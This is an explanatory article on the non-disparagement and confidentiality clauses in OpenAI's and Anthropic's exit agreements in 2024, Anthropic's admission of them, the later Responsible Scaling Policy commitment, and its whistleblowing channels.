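# Anthropic's non-disparagement clauses: the 2024 disclosure, the change of policy and the comparison with other AI labs

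## Exit agreements, non-disparagement clauses and the OpenAI case of May 2024

A non-disparagement clause is a contract term in which a person promises not to say negative things about a company, sometimes even true ones. Employers often ask for one when somebody leaves. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had been asking departing staff to make this promise for life and had forbidden them to mention it. Some weeks later Anthropic, the rival company that develops the Claude models, faced the same question about similar terms in some of its own severance agreements.

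Non-disparagement clauses are common in business. They caused more alarm when AI companies used them because these companies describe their own technology as potentially catastrophic. Outsiders have few ways to check how the companies handle that danger, and one of them is listening to former employees.

### What a departing employee may sign

People in the industry use "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement) for several different promises. The most familiar one protects trade secrets. Employees usually make it when they join, and it covers code, research results, plans and other inside information, often long after the job ends. They can still say that the company is behaving badly, as long as the criticism is based on public information.

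A non-disparagement clause restricts criticism, regardless of where the facts come from. A confidentiality-of-agreement clause forbids the signer from revealing an agreement's contents and sometimes its existence.

The default severance letter that a Silicon Valley law firm gave to one startup shows the usual wording of exit agreements and non-disparagement clauses. The signer agrees not to make "any false, disparaging or derogatory statements" about the company, its people, its business or its finances. Because of the "or", the clause also covers true statements that are derogatory. It applies to statements made to media outlets, industry groups, financial institutions, and current or former employees, consultants, clients and customers. Regulators are not on the list, so a complaint to a government agency would seem to fall outside the clause. The clause has no end date and no exception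 for safety concerns.

The letter's confidentiality clause makes the severance pay conditional on the signer not disclosing the letter's terms or the negotiations behind it, unless the law requires disclosure or the company agrees to it in writing. The clause does not expressly forbid admitting that a letter exists. But the promise not to disparage is one of the letter's terms, so a signer who explains "I agreed not to criticise them" breaks confidentiality. Companies usually want such clauses for financial reasons, so that the next person they dismiss does not know what the last one got. Hiding the non-disparagement promise may be only a side effect, but the result is still a concealed non-disparagement agreement, which the signer is not allowed to mention.

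Both clauses are common in severance agreements, which offer departing employees, usually those dismissed or laid off, extra pay in return for promises such as giving up legal claims. Most American employers have no duty to pay severance, according to a March article in Fortune (2023), which called confidentiality and non-disparagement the two standard provisions. A new US labour board decision on these provisions had prompted the article, and one employment lawyer expected the decision to favour employees. In January, Amy Spurling, a software founder with more than two decades in human resources, had told Fortune (2023) that she had "never seen a release agreement that didn't include" a non-disparagement clause.

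### What concealment does to silence

The two clauses together do more harm than either does alone, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a hundred people have left a company, thirty of them have a serious criticism of it, and fifteen of those thirty would voice it if they were free to.

If nobody has signed anything, fifteen people speak up. An outsider who knows roughly what share of critics go public can estimate that there are about thirty critics in all. A confidentiality clause on its own changes little. The same fifteen still speak, but the public doesn't learn how much severance they received.

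If eighty of the hundred sign a non-disparagement clause that everyone knows about, twenty remain free to speak. Six of those twenty are critics, and three speak out. The outsider loses information but can look at the twenty alone. Three in twenty is the same rate as fifteen in a hundred, so the estimate is still about thirty critics.

If the eighty signers may not mention the clause, an outsider sees three critics among a hundred people who all seem free to speak, and concludes that only six were unhappy. That is a fifth of the true number, and nothing the outsider can see would reveal the error. The example assumes that signers are no unhappier than anyone else. Where a company offers these agreements mainly to people it has dismissed, that assumption understates the signers' unhappiness, and the error is larger.

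Concealed agreements do further harm when the public learns that they exist but not who signed them. People cannot distinguish a former employee who thinks well of the company from one who took money to keep quiet, so even sincere praise loses some credibility.

### New money and earned money

What the company offers in return for a signature matters as much as what the clause forbids. In an ordinary severance agreement, the company offers new money, typically some weeks' or months' pay. An employee who refuses to sign goes without a payment they were not already owed.

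Vested equity is different because it consists of company shares or units that an employee has already earned. At a startup, it can be worth far more than the salary. An employer that lets employees keep it only if they sign an agreement offers them nothing new and threatens to take away pay for work already done. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

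Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, says he lost his job shortly before equity worth close to a million dollars would have vested. He says OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed the exit documents, and that he refused. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, a June 2024 newsletter, conceded that this was at least "real consideration", the legal term for what each side gives in a bargain, but suspected that the company had timed the dismissal to gain leverage. Most of the people discussed below, by contrast, had already earned what they stood to lose.

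### OpenAI's exit agreement

Piper's article of 17 May came days after Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him, had left the company. Leike's first public explanation was only "I resigned." Former staff said almost nothing because the exit agreement, which Piper had seen, barred them from criticising OpenAI for life. Acknowledging that the agreement existed also violated it. Anyone who declined to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

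Daniel Kokotajlo had declined to sign. He joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. In a statement that thezvi reproduced, he recalled that the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI had made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he did not sign. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more. He told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

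He valued the equity at roughly US$1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, in a New York Times report that the NZ Herald reprinted; TIME gave a figure of about $2 million. Piper wrote at first that he had to surrender the equity. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's, so it seems that he refused to sign fully expecting to lose the equity, and that the company did not carry out its threat. He remained bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining, but took on no new ones when he left.

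Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 18 May. He confirmed that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, repeated that the company had never used it, and apologised, writing "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Four days later Piper published a second report, based on leaked documents, that made his claim not to have known harder to accept. Vox had obtained incorporation papers for the company that holds OpenAI's equity, with Altman's signature dated 10 April 2023. Under these papers, former employees would lose their vested equity if they did not sign a general release within 60 days. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision went back to 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. His own name was on a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition.

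A signature does not prove that Altman had read or remembered the clause. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked about the contradiction. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). One of them, Todor Markov, declared to the court that Altman had lied to employees about what he knew of the exit agreements.

The leaked papers also showed how OpenAI obtained signatures. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination documents expired after seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks, a company representative answered that not signing "could impact your equity". When another hired a lawyer and refused to sign, OpenAI instead threatened to let him keep his units but exclude him from future tender offers, occasional events where a private company lets staff sell their shares. Units that nobody can sell are worth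 little in practice, but a company that excludes people from tender offers can still truthfully say it has never taken back anyone's equity. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell on equal terms and that it did not expect this to change, but it did not promise that they always would.

### The memo and the mutual exception

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees promising not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The company said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork and release former staff from existing obligations "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Quartz's summary of a CNBC report included the same statement.

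In a mutual agreement, the company and the employee each promise not to disparage the other. OpenAI gave no reason in its statement for the exception for these agreements. It probably covered only a few people, but they were senior. In a LessWrong discussion a week later, Piper named Sutskever as one and thought Anthropic's leaders, several of whom had come from OpenAI, were likely others. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher whom the company had released from his non-disparagement agreement, guessed much the same.

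The letters differed in a way that matters legally. OpenAI told some former staff that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which leaves the obligation in the contract and commits the company only to not acting on it. It told another that it was "releasing" him from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation provisions only, which formally ends those obligations. One recipient, by then working on AI evaluations at the research group METR, doubted the legal weight of an email because the original agreement required both parties to sign any change.

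### The canary proposal

These exchanges took place beneath *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (aysja, 2024), posted on 30 May on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. aysja wanted to find out who was still under a non-disparagement obligation but could not say so. The idea borrows from the warrant canary. An internet company that has never received a secret surveillance order says so on its website and removes the statement if an order arrives. Readers who notice the removal can infer that the company has received an order, even though it has not disclosed one.

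*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed that former employees who were free to criticise the company say so publicly or by email, and aysja would record their statements in a spreadsheet. Each statement would make the silence of the others more noticeable. The post listed more than 500 people who might have signed non-disparagement agreements, five of whom had publicly reported being released. Some of those who might have signed held senior positions at the American and British government AI safety institutes, which the post considered hard to reconcile with an undisclosed promise not to criticise a leading developer.

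One commenter pointed out that warrant canaries work because the American government has much less power to compel false statements than to forbid true ones, and that a private contract might not have that limit. A future agreement could in principle require the signer to deny that it existed. A more immediate problem was that some people could not reveal their release even after OpenAI had granted it. The company had released a man who had worked there in 2017 from his promise not to disparage it, but he noticed that he still had a duty not to reveal that the promise had existed. He felt unable to announce his release until he had written to OpenAI's human resources staff and got permission.

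Piper thought the low count was misleading. About half a dozen former employees had since told her that OpenAI had released them, and she had heard from nobody who was left out except those with mutual agreements. She was not surprised that most people stayed out of a public controversy. Her evidence is better than the spreadsheet's on how widely OpenAI released people, but it could not show whether any particular official who had said nothing had been released, which was aysja's main worry. Hilton objected that disparaging companies is hardly part of such officials' work, and that the post had read a clause against interfering with OpenAI's business relationships far too broadly. On 1 June aysja added a note admitting that he might be right.

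It is hard to judge how much criticism the clause suppressed. The METR researcher had assumed that it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism and could not recall worrying about financial penalties. In the researcher's experience, people were held back more by ordinary confidentiality agreements, the labs' informal power over collaborators and colleagues, and a wish to look like a neutral expert. Removing non-disparagement clauses does not remove these other pressures.

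On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, including Kokotajlo and Hilton, published an open letter, which thezvi reprinted in full. They asked all advanced AI companies to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and not to retaliate by "hindering any vested economic benefit". Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who had worked at Anthropic, wrote that he had signed partly to make clear the demand was not aimed at OpenAI alone.

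## How Anthropic's clauses became public and what the company admitted

Soon after Altman's apology of 18 May 2024, a commenter on a LessWrong thread about former OpenAI staff who had moved to government jobs asked whether anyone had evidence that Anthropic or Google DeepMind definitely did not use non-disparagement agreements. Somebody replied with a link to a prediction market, where people bet on how a question will turn out. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gave a proper answer about six weeks later.

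### Habryka's comment

Around the end of June, Habryka commented that he was confident, from private information he could not share, that Anthropic had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements similar to OpenAI's, and that non-disclosure agreements covered these too. He said Anthropic had offered at least one employee a "significant financial incentive" to promise never to say anything bad about the company, or anything that might hurt its business, and never to tell anyone about the promise.

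He knew of nothing at Anthropic like OpenAI's threat to withhold vested equity. He still thought the effect on public discussion was "similarly bad", and especially sad in a company that claimed its employees could hold it accountable.

Habryka's opening sentence was broader than he intended. A full-time Anthropic employee took "employees" to mean all of them and was confused, because they had found no such clause in their own contract, which they had read before signing and again a few days earlier. Habryka replied that he had meant at least one employee, and he added "at least some" to the comment. *AI #71*, the early July issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, quoted the comment as it stood before the correction. Habryka also used "employee" for both current and former staff, which he said was deliberate, to make his sources harder to identify.

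Habryka refused to guess how many times Anthropic had done this, for the same reason. Another commenter, who opposed Anthropic's work but wanted people to be able to trust each other's promises of secrecy, asked whether Habryka's source had broken a contract by talking to him. Habryka declined to answer and called this "glomarization", which means refusing to confirm or deny something whatever the truth is, so that the refusal reveals nothing. Someone else, with no inside knowledge, thought it mattered whether a source could rightly expect the company to drop the agreement once the company learned of it.

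So readers had only a named person's claim, which they could not check. It was narrow enough that a single former employee could confirm it, if free to speak.

### The first replies

One reader asked whether anyone from Anthropic wanted to say explicitly that they were not under such an agreement. This was a small version of the canary proposal, since only people without an agreement could say so.

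A current employee replied that they were under no such agreement, that Anthropic had never offered them one, and that they would refuse to sign any agreement whose existence they had to keep secret. They were the second current employee, after the one who had reread their contract, to report having signed no such agreement. These replies prove little about severance because, as one commenter pointed out, OpenAI's current employees would not have signed its exit paperwork either, or even known that it existed. They do count against the possibility that Anthropic put a non-disparagement clause in everyone's contract on joining.

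A former employee who had left in June 2023 first wrote only that he was not under any such agreement. Somebody objected that the same was true of Daniel Kokotajlo, who had avoided OpenAI's clause by refusing to sign it. The former employee then confirmed that Anthropic had offered him neither an agreement nor any incentive to sign one. Zvi concluded that the practice was "at least not universal", and added that nobody knew how common it was.

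Another commenter presumed that this man had resigned and that Anthropic had therefore offered him no severance agreement. That would fit a practice of using non-disparagement clauses only in severance agreements, but it would also fit one that varied by country, year or manager. One case is not enough to tell which practice Anthropic followed.

### McCandlish's statement

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's cofounders, replied for the company in the same thread. His user account was new and unverified, so a reader pointed out that Jack Clark, another cofounder, had confirmed on X that the comment was the company's official position. The ID of Clark's post, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to 21:26 UTC on 4 July 2024, so McCandlish must have written his statement by then. Zvi published *AI #71* on LessWrong the next day with Habryka's comment but no reply from the company, and reprinted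 McCandlish's statement in full in the following issue.

McCandlish first wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity, and that nobody had ever risked losing it for criticising the company. This agrees with what Habryka had said, and no former employee in the thread contradicted it.

McCandlish's main admission was that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms "by default in severance agreements", and also in some employment contracts outside the United States. He was describing a routine practice, whereas Habryka's comment had established one case at most.

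He also wrote that this routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission "even in these narrow cases". Habryka objected that putting the clause in every severance agreement sounded like the opposite of narrow. Another commenter replied that companies usually offer severance only to people they fire or lay off, and cited the man who had left in June 2023. Habryka agreed that this would make the statement "substantially more accurate". He asked McCandlish whether people who resigned had received severance agreements too, and under what conditions.

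In the same exchange, McCandlish said that Anthropic had put non-disparagement terms in some of its foreign employment contracts, but did not name the countries or say how many people had signed. Employees who sign such a contract make the promise while still working for the company and get no severance pay for it. Habryka then wrote that it would have been "very weird" to put such a clause into a contract at the start of employment, and that not even OpenAI had done so. The admission about foreign contracts drew much less attention than the severance agreements, although in one respect it went further than anything Habryka had alleged.

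McCandlish made three more points about the clauses:

- Anthropic had been going through its standard agreements since 1 June and removing the terms.
- Anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement was free to state that fact, and the company regretted that "some previous agreements were unclear on this point".
- If a signer wanted to raise concerns about safety at Anthropic, the company would welcome them and would not enforce the agreement.

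The last of these was a promise not to enforce existing agreements on the subject of safety. Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who had once worked at Anthropic, asked whether the company would enforce them on everything else. He found that surprising. If Anthropic thought it wrong to ask future employees for non-disparagement agreements, he wrote, it should surely want to free past employees from theirs.

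aysja, who had written the canary proposal, complained that McCandlish had not addressed Habryka's two main points, which were that non-disclosure agreements covered the non-disparagement agreements and that Anthropic had used money to get people to sign. The second complaint seems too harsh, because McCandlish had conceded the financial incentive by saying that the clauses were in severance agreements. On concealment aysja was right. McCandlish had dealt with it only in his remark about unclear agreements.

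The rest of the statement described Anthropic's other safeguards, including an anonymous line for employees to report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's published policy on managing catastrophic risk. An employee explained in the thread that reports went through an outside platform, which people could still use after leaving the company, and by default reached the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was McCandlish himself. Someone who did not trust him could go to the board, where Daniela Amodei handled such reports. One reader wanted a board member other than her or Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to handle them, and the employee offered to suggest it. A line like this may well help staff raise problems inside the company, but it does not help former employees who want to tell the public about them.

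### The dispute over "unclear"

Habryka quoted the sentence about unclear agreements and wrote that it seemed, as far as he could tell, "a straightforward lie?" He said that at least one employee had received an agreement that very clearly barred any mention of the non-disparagement clause, and that there was "no ambiguity in the agreements that I have seen". This was the first time he indicated that he had seen the documents himself.

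Nanda then confirmed this from his own experience, writing that he had signed a concealed non-disparagement agreement when he left Anthropic in mid-2022. He wrote that it was "very explicit" that he could not discuss the agreement's existence or terms, and that he did not see how he could be misreading it. Anthropic had by then released him, so he was free to disclose it.

Nanda later published the wording of both clauses in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*. In the first, "each party agrees" not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, or about its directors, officers or employees. It exempts whistleblowing protected by British employment law, reporting crimes and regulatory breaches, and taking part in investigations. In the second, both parties agree to keep confidential the "terms and existence of this agreement" and the circumstances that led to his departure. Nanda left out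 some legal boilerplate and two limited exceptions he had asked for, which he did not think changed anything. An independent lawyer had explained the agreement to him before he signed, so it is even less likely that he misread it.

The word "existence" settles the matter for this agreement. Nobody could call it unclear whether Nanda was allowed to say he had signed.

However, McCandlish had written only that "some" agreements were unclear, and that may have been true. Someone who had signed a letter like the startup's, which did not expressly ban admitting that it existed, could have been unsure what they were allowed to say. Nanda's agreement cites a British statute and refers to him as a consultant, so Anthropic's American severance agreements may have used different wording. McCandlish's statement could then have been accurate about some agreements but misleading overall, because McCandlish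 apologised for the vague agreements and did not mention the explicit ones.

Calling this a lie also requires believing that McCandlish knew about the explicit ones. Nanda doubted that he did, writing that it would not "massively surprise" him if McCandlish had been unaware of Nanda's agreement. Another commenter guessed that McCandlish was genuinely confused, and that Anthropic also had non-disparagement agreements with no secrecy clause. Ignorance is plausible for one cofounder but a weaker excuse for the company, since Clark had confirmed the statement as its official position, Anthropic was itself a party to Nanda's agreement, and by McCandlish's account it had been reviewing its standard agreements for more than a month.

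One commenter defended the wording on different grounds, arguing that everyone knows what a spokesperson means by "unclear on this point", so it was not a lie, and that Habryka had already won. Someone disagreed, replying that McCandlish had meant to suggest the agreements were merely vague about secrecy, and offered to bet on how a randomly selected reader would understand the phrase.

In his one follow-up, McCandlish wrote, "We're not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement." He said everyone who had signed one was now free to say so, whether or not a non-disclosure clause had previously stopped them. He also said Anthropic would keep honouring its own obligations, for example under mutual agreements, and told signers with concerns to email the human resources department.

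This removed any suggestion of a denial, but it was not the confirmation Habryka had requested. He asked again, explicitly, whether Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign confidential non-disparagement agreements, and he wanted the answer on the record. LessWrong's page of everything McCandlish has posted there, *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, lists only the two comments, so he never gave that answer in the discussion. Nanda's published clauses make the company's confirmation unnecessary for his own case, but not for anyone else's.

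Nanda did not think he was the person Habryka had in mind. If he was right, at least two people received such agreements. Habryka's wording slightly supports this, because he described a promise not to say anything that might hurt Anthropic's business, and the clauses Nanda published contain no such promise. But Habryka may have been paraphrasing loosely. He was comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, and *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* described OpenAI's agreements in similar terms, as covering any action that might damage the company's finances or reputation.

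### Why the company waited until July

Another commenter asked why Anthropic had taken so long, and wrote that the company should have revealed the agreements when the OpenAI news broke, not after Habryka had "connected the dots" and built up pressure.

By McCandlish's account, Anthropic began removing the terms on 1 June, fifteen days after Piper's first article, nine days after OpenAI's memo to its former staff and two days after the canary proposal. The company is the only source for that date. If the date is right, Habryka's comment cannot have prompted the change, although the publicity about OpenAI probably did. Anthropic then made no public statement about the agreements for nearly five weeks, until Habryka's comment had drawn attention to them.

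The startup founder who had shared the severance letter cautioned against reading much into the delay. He wrote that legal changes take time, that the matter was much smaller than at OpenAI, and that hardly anyone had been thinking about such clauses until very recently. This reasonably explains why Anthropic was still revising its contracts in July, but not why it kept quiet about the revision. The company did not need new templates to tell former employees that they could mention their agreements, and McCandlish eventually told them in one sentence.

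The delay disadvantaged people who had signed such agreements. When Nanda signed the open letter to all advanced AI companies on 4 June, he was under a non-disparagement agreement with Anthropic that he could not mention. He therefore could not give readers his best reason for saying that the letter was not aimed at OpenAI alone.

### What Anthropic did not answer

Several people asked how widely the company had used these agreements. aysja wanted to know whether Anthropic had asked all departing employees to sign or only some, and if only some, how it had chosen them. Habryka asked what fraction of past employees had received the offer. McCandlish gave no numbers in either comment, and Habryka was protecting his sources, so the thread doesn't show how many people signed. One signer came forward there, and Habryka's account makes a second likely.

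McCandlish also did not say whether anyone who resigned voluntarily had received the terms. Other companies usually reserve severance for people they dismiss, which suggests that few who resigned had received them. Nanda's case does not settle the question, because he wrote only that he had left with a separation agreement and a cash payment.

A commenter called kave also raised the question of who had added the clauses. kave thought it would be somewhat less bad if a lawyer had included them unprompted in a first draft and no employee had ever objected, and much worse if Anthropic's leaders had asked for them or had insisted on keeping them when a departing employee wanted them out. McCandlish called the terms "standard" and did not say which of these had happened.

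## What Anthropic changed and what its former employees may now say

In July 2024 Anthropic told people who had signed its non-disparagement agreements that they could now disclose that they had signed, and promised not to enforce the agreements against anyone raising safety concerns. It was already removing the terms from its standard paperwork. It released Neel Nanda from his whole agreement. What a former employee may say therefore depends on which of these changes apply to them.

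### Removal, permission, non-enforcement and release

Removing the terms from standard agreements helps only people who leave later, because changing a template does not change contracts already signed. McCandlish also spoke only of "standard agreements", which does not rule out similar terms in an individually negotiated settlement, for example one that ends a legal dispute.

McCandlish's permission to disclose applies to existing signers, including those bound to secrecy, but it covers only the fact that they signed. He did not mention the other things a confidentiality clause usually protects, such as the amount of severance or, in Nanda's agreement, the circumstances of the departure. A signer who publishes her severance amount may still be in breach.

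Outsiders also benefit from the permission only if signers use it. In the earlier example of a hundred former employees, the public can correct its estimate once it knows which eighty signed, but it can't tell a signer who prefers to stay quiet from someone who never signed. Anthropic could have helped by publishing the number of signers without identifying anyone.

Anthropic promised not to enforce the clauses against signers who wanted to "raise concerns about safety at Anthropic". The promise is most naturally read as covering public criticism as well as private messages to the company. McCandlish called such concerns "feedback", which might suggest only private messages, but a promise limited to those would protect signers very little.

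Only a release, like the one in OpenAI's letters to former staff, ends the obligation itself on every subject. A signer who has just the non-enforcement promise must guess, before speaking, whether the company would agree that her criticism is about safety. She also has to trust that future managers, or a future owner, will keep the promise. A court might well hold Anthropic to it if she had relied on it, but she would first have to win that argument, and her evidence would be one cofounder's comment on a web forum, which another cofounder had confirmed on X. A cautious lawyer would probably tell her to ask for a signed letter.

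McCandlish did not answer in the thread Nanda's question about enforcement on other subjects. Nanda later added to his comment that Anthropic had released him personally from the entire agreement, and had "not just made a specific safety exception". He wrote that the company's position on other employees remained unclear, but he took his release as a good sign.

There is no public evidence that Anthropic released anyone else, and it does not appear to have announced a general release. This is only weak evidence that the others are still bound, because hardly any signers have identified themselves and someone released quietly might see no reason to publicise it. McCandlish invited signers with concerns to email human resources, so Anthropic may have been granting releases on request. If so, the arrangement favoured people who had heard about the thread and did not mind telling their former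 employer that they wanted to be free to criticise it.

### What stayed in force

When McCandlish spoke of honouring mutual agreements, he meant that Anthropic would still not disparage the signers or reveal what it had promised to keep confidential. He did not exclude people with mutual agreements from the permission to disclose or from the safety promise, and Anthropic released Nanda even though his agreement was mutual. OpenAI's similar-sounding exception in May, by contrast, left former staff bound if their agreements were mutual.

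Anyone without a release was still bound by the original non-disparagement promise on all subjects other than safety. McCandlish's comments did not change the ordinary confidentiality agreements that protect trade secrets and other inside information, nor did they restore the legal claims that signers had given up in return for severance.

### The commitment in the Responsible Scaling Policy

Three months later Anthropic put part of this into a formal policy. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 15 October 2024, added a two-sentence commitment on employee agreements. Version 1.0 dated from September 2023, when, by McCandlish's account, the company still used non-disparagement terms by default. The change log for version 2.0 does not list the commitment separately and refers only to "new procedures related to internal governance".

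In the first sentence Anthropic promises not to "impose" non-disparagement terms that could "impede or discourage" people from "publicly raising safety concerns" about the company. The promise covers employees, job candidates and former employees. Including candidates and employees matters because people who signed the foreign employment contracts had agreed to non-disparagement when they joined. The list does not mention contractors or consultants. Nanda's agreement described him as a consultant, so whether the promise covered someone in his position would depend on how broadly Anthropic read "employees".

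The phrase "could impede or discourage" is the strongest part of the text, because a clause can break this commitment without forbidding anything about safety, if its wording is vague enough to deter people from speaking. The word "publicly" also improves on the July statement by making clear that Anthropic did not mean only private feedback.

"Impose" is harder to interpret. An employee can refuse a severance agreement, so one could argue that the company never imposes its terms. The second sentence mostly resolves this, because it covers any agreement with a non-disparagement clause that Anthropic may "offer". Such a clause "will not preclude raising safety concerns" or stop the signer from disclosing that the clause exists.

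That second sentence also shows that Anthropic did not give up non-disparagement clauses. It can still pay a departing employee never to criticise its products, its leaders' honesty or its treatment of staff, as long as the clause lets her raise safety concerns and tell people that it exists. One commenter in the July thread had written that they wouldn't use non-disparagement agreements if they ran Anthropic. The commitment doesn't go that far, but it does rule out new concealed agreements. As with the July permission, the right to disclose covers the clause's "existence", so the signer may still have to keep its wording and the payment secret.

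Both sentences concern the future, and neither mentions agreements that people signed before October 2024, so it is unclear whether the policy covers those agreements. Anthropic could be said to "impose" an old obligation on a former employee for as long as it refuses to release her, and the mention of former employees gives that reading some support. But that mention could equally refer to people who negotiate a new settlement after leaving.

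#### Who decides what a safety concern is

The policy does not define "safety concerns". It deals mainly with catastrophic risks, but the commitment is not limited to them. The term clearly covers a complaint that Anthropic tested a model too hastily. It is much less clear whether it covers criticism of the company's lobbying or its military customers, or a claim that its leaders misled staff.

The Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". A footnote in version 2.0 added that the company would follow the judgment of that officer or the chief executive where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, and would try to clarify the text in the next update. Alongside version 2.0, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, another cofounder, would take over the role from McCandlish. The people who interpret the exception are therefore senior figures in the company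 that the clause protects from criticism.

Their interpretation would not bind a court. If Anthropic wrote the safety exception into a contract and later sued the signer, a judge would decide what the exception meant. If the exception were only in the policy, the signer would be in a weaker position, because Anthropic calls the policy a "voluntary framework" and she probably could not sue to enforce it. Anthropic also commits to a roughly annual outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedural commitments. A reviewer could easily check the commitment on non-disparagement by reading a sample of severance agreements, but the policy does not require the review to include it.

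#### From version 2.0 to version 3.4

The wording has not changed since. It is identical in version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective 31 March 2025, and version 2.2 that May amended only a point about security against insiders. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026, dropped the promise to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models at an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did, but it kept the two sentences on employee agreements word for word. That Anthropic retained this commitment while loosening much larger ones is modest evidence that it means to keep it.

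Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, has the same text and appears to be the latest version. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on recent changes to the policy, and none of its headings is about employee agreements. The company could still withdraw the commitment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would propose the change, and the board would approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The company would have to publish the new version by the day it took effect, so it could not drop the commitment secretly.

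### A worked example

Suppose a woman left Anthropic in 2023 and signed a severance agreement with clauses like Nanda's, one against disparagement and one that kept the agreement's existence secret. She had also signed an ordinary confidentiality agreement when she joined. The table shows what she could say under each arrangement alone. Answers marked "inference" follow from the wording, but Anthropic has not explicitly confirmed them.

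| What she wants to say | Original terms | July 2024 statement | RSP commitment | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) She signed a non-disparagement agreement | No | Yes | Yes under a new agreement; probably yes under hers (inference) | Yes, if the release includes the secrecy clause (inference) |
| (b) Safety testing was rushed | No, unless whistleblower law protects her (inference) | Still a breach on paper, but Anthropic has promised not to enforce | Yes under a new agreement; probably yes under hers (inference) | Yes |
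| (c) Managers treated staff badly | No, unless employment law protects her (inference) | No, unless it amounts to a safety concern (inference) | No protection, unless it amounts to a safety concern (inference) | Yes |
| (d) A trade secret | No | No (inference) | No (inference) | No (inference) |

The release makes the most difference to her complaint about managers. Suppose she wants to say that a manager sidelined a colleague who had objected to a launch date. This complaint is about both how the company treats its staff and how it handles safety objections. Unless she has a release, she has to predict how Anthropic would classify it, and she may stay silent rather than risk her severance money.

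She may say that the testing was rushed, but the test schedule, results and internal messages that would prove it are probably confidential, and none of the remedies changes that. She could therefore make the accusation but be unable to publish her evidence, leaving the public to choose between her word and the company's. The METR researcher who once worked at OpenAI thought ordinary confidentiality held people back more than non-disparagement did, and this example shows how that could happen.

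### The internal reporting channel

Someone who reports a problem inside the company can include confidential evidence, because the company already has it. In July 2024, McCandlish cited Anthropic's anonymous reporting line as one of the company's safeguards. In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to keeping an anonymous reporting process, protecting people who used it from retaliation, and letting reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to the board.

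Anthropic published the detailed rules in December 2025 as its "RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy". The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies, released a first assessment on 18 December, *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). It called the policy partial because it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Other policies, which Anthropic had not published, cover other misconduct and violations of law. Under the published policy, people can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer.

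AIWI welcomed the publication. It counted Anthropic as the second major AI company to publish such a policy, after OpenAI in October 2024, and the first to do so without pressure from regulators or a scandal, although AIWI's own campaign, with more than 35 signatories, had been pressing for publication since July 2025. AIWI also called Anthropic the first frontier AI company to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its reporting system, but had no details of how this would work. It wanted to clarify how the policy fitted with Anthropic's unpublished ones, which outside partners it covered, and what legal basis the company had for describing internal reports as protected from retaliation. AIWI had so far judged mainly the policy's openness and planned a fuller evaluation of its quality.

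Anthropic revised the policy internally in February 2026 and posted the new version on 24 March, adding more ways to report and a way to ask informal questions about possible violations. Under the current RSP, staff can choose between recipients, at least one of whom is an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives quarterly updates. If a report concerns that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member, who could be Dario or Daniela Amodei, as one reader had worried in 2024. By July 2026 Anthropic listed two more channels for staff, an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety suggestions.

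None of this replaces public speech. The reporting line is for breaches of the RSP, so an employee who thinks that Anthropic follows the policy faithfully but that the policy is too weak has no breach to report. The company also investigates itself. Even when it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it promises to tell the board but says only that it "may" tell the public, so governments and customers might never hear about a problem that an internal report uncovered. One reader of an Anthropic post about the reporting line asked where a worried employee could go to warn a government, a need that an internal line cannot meet.

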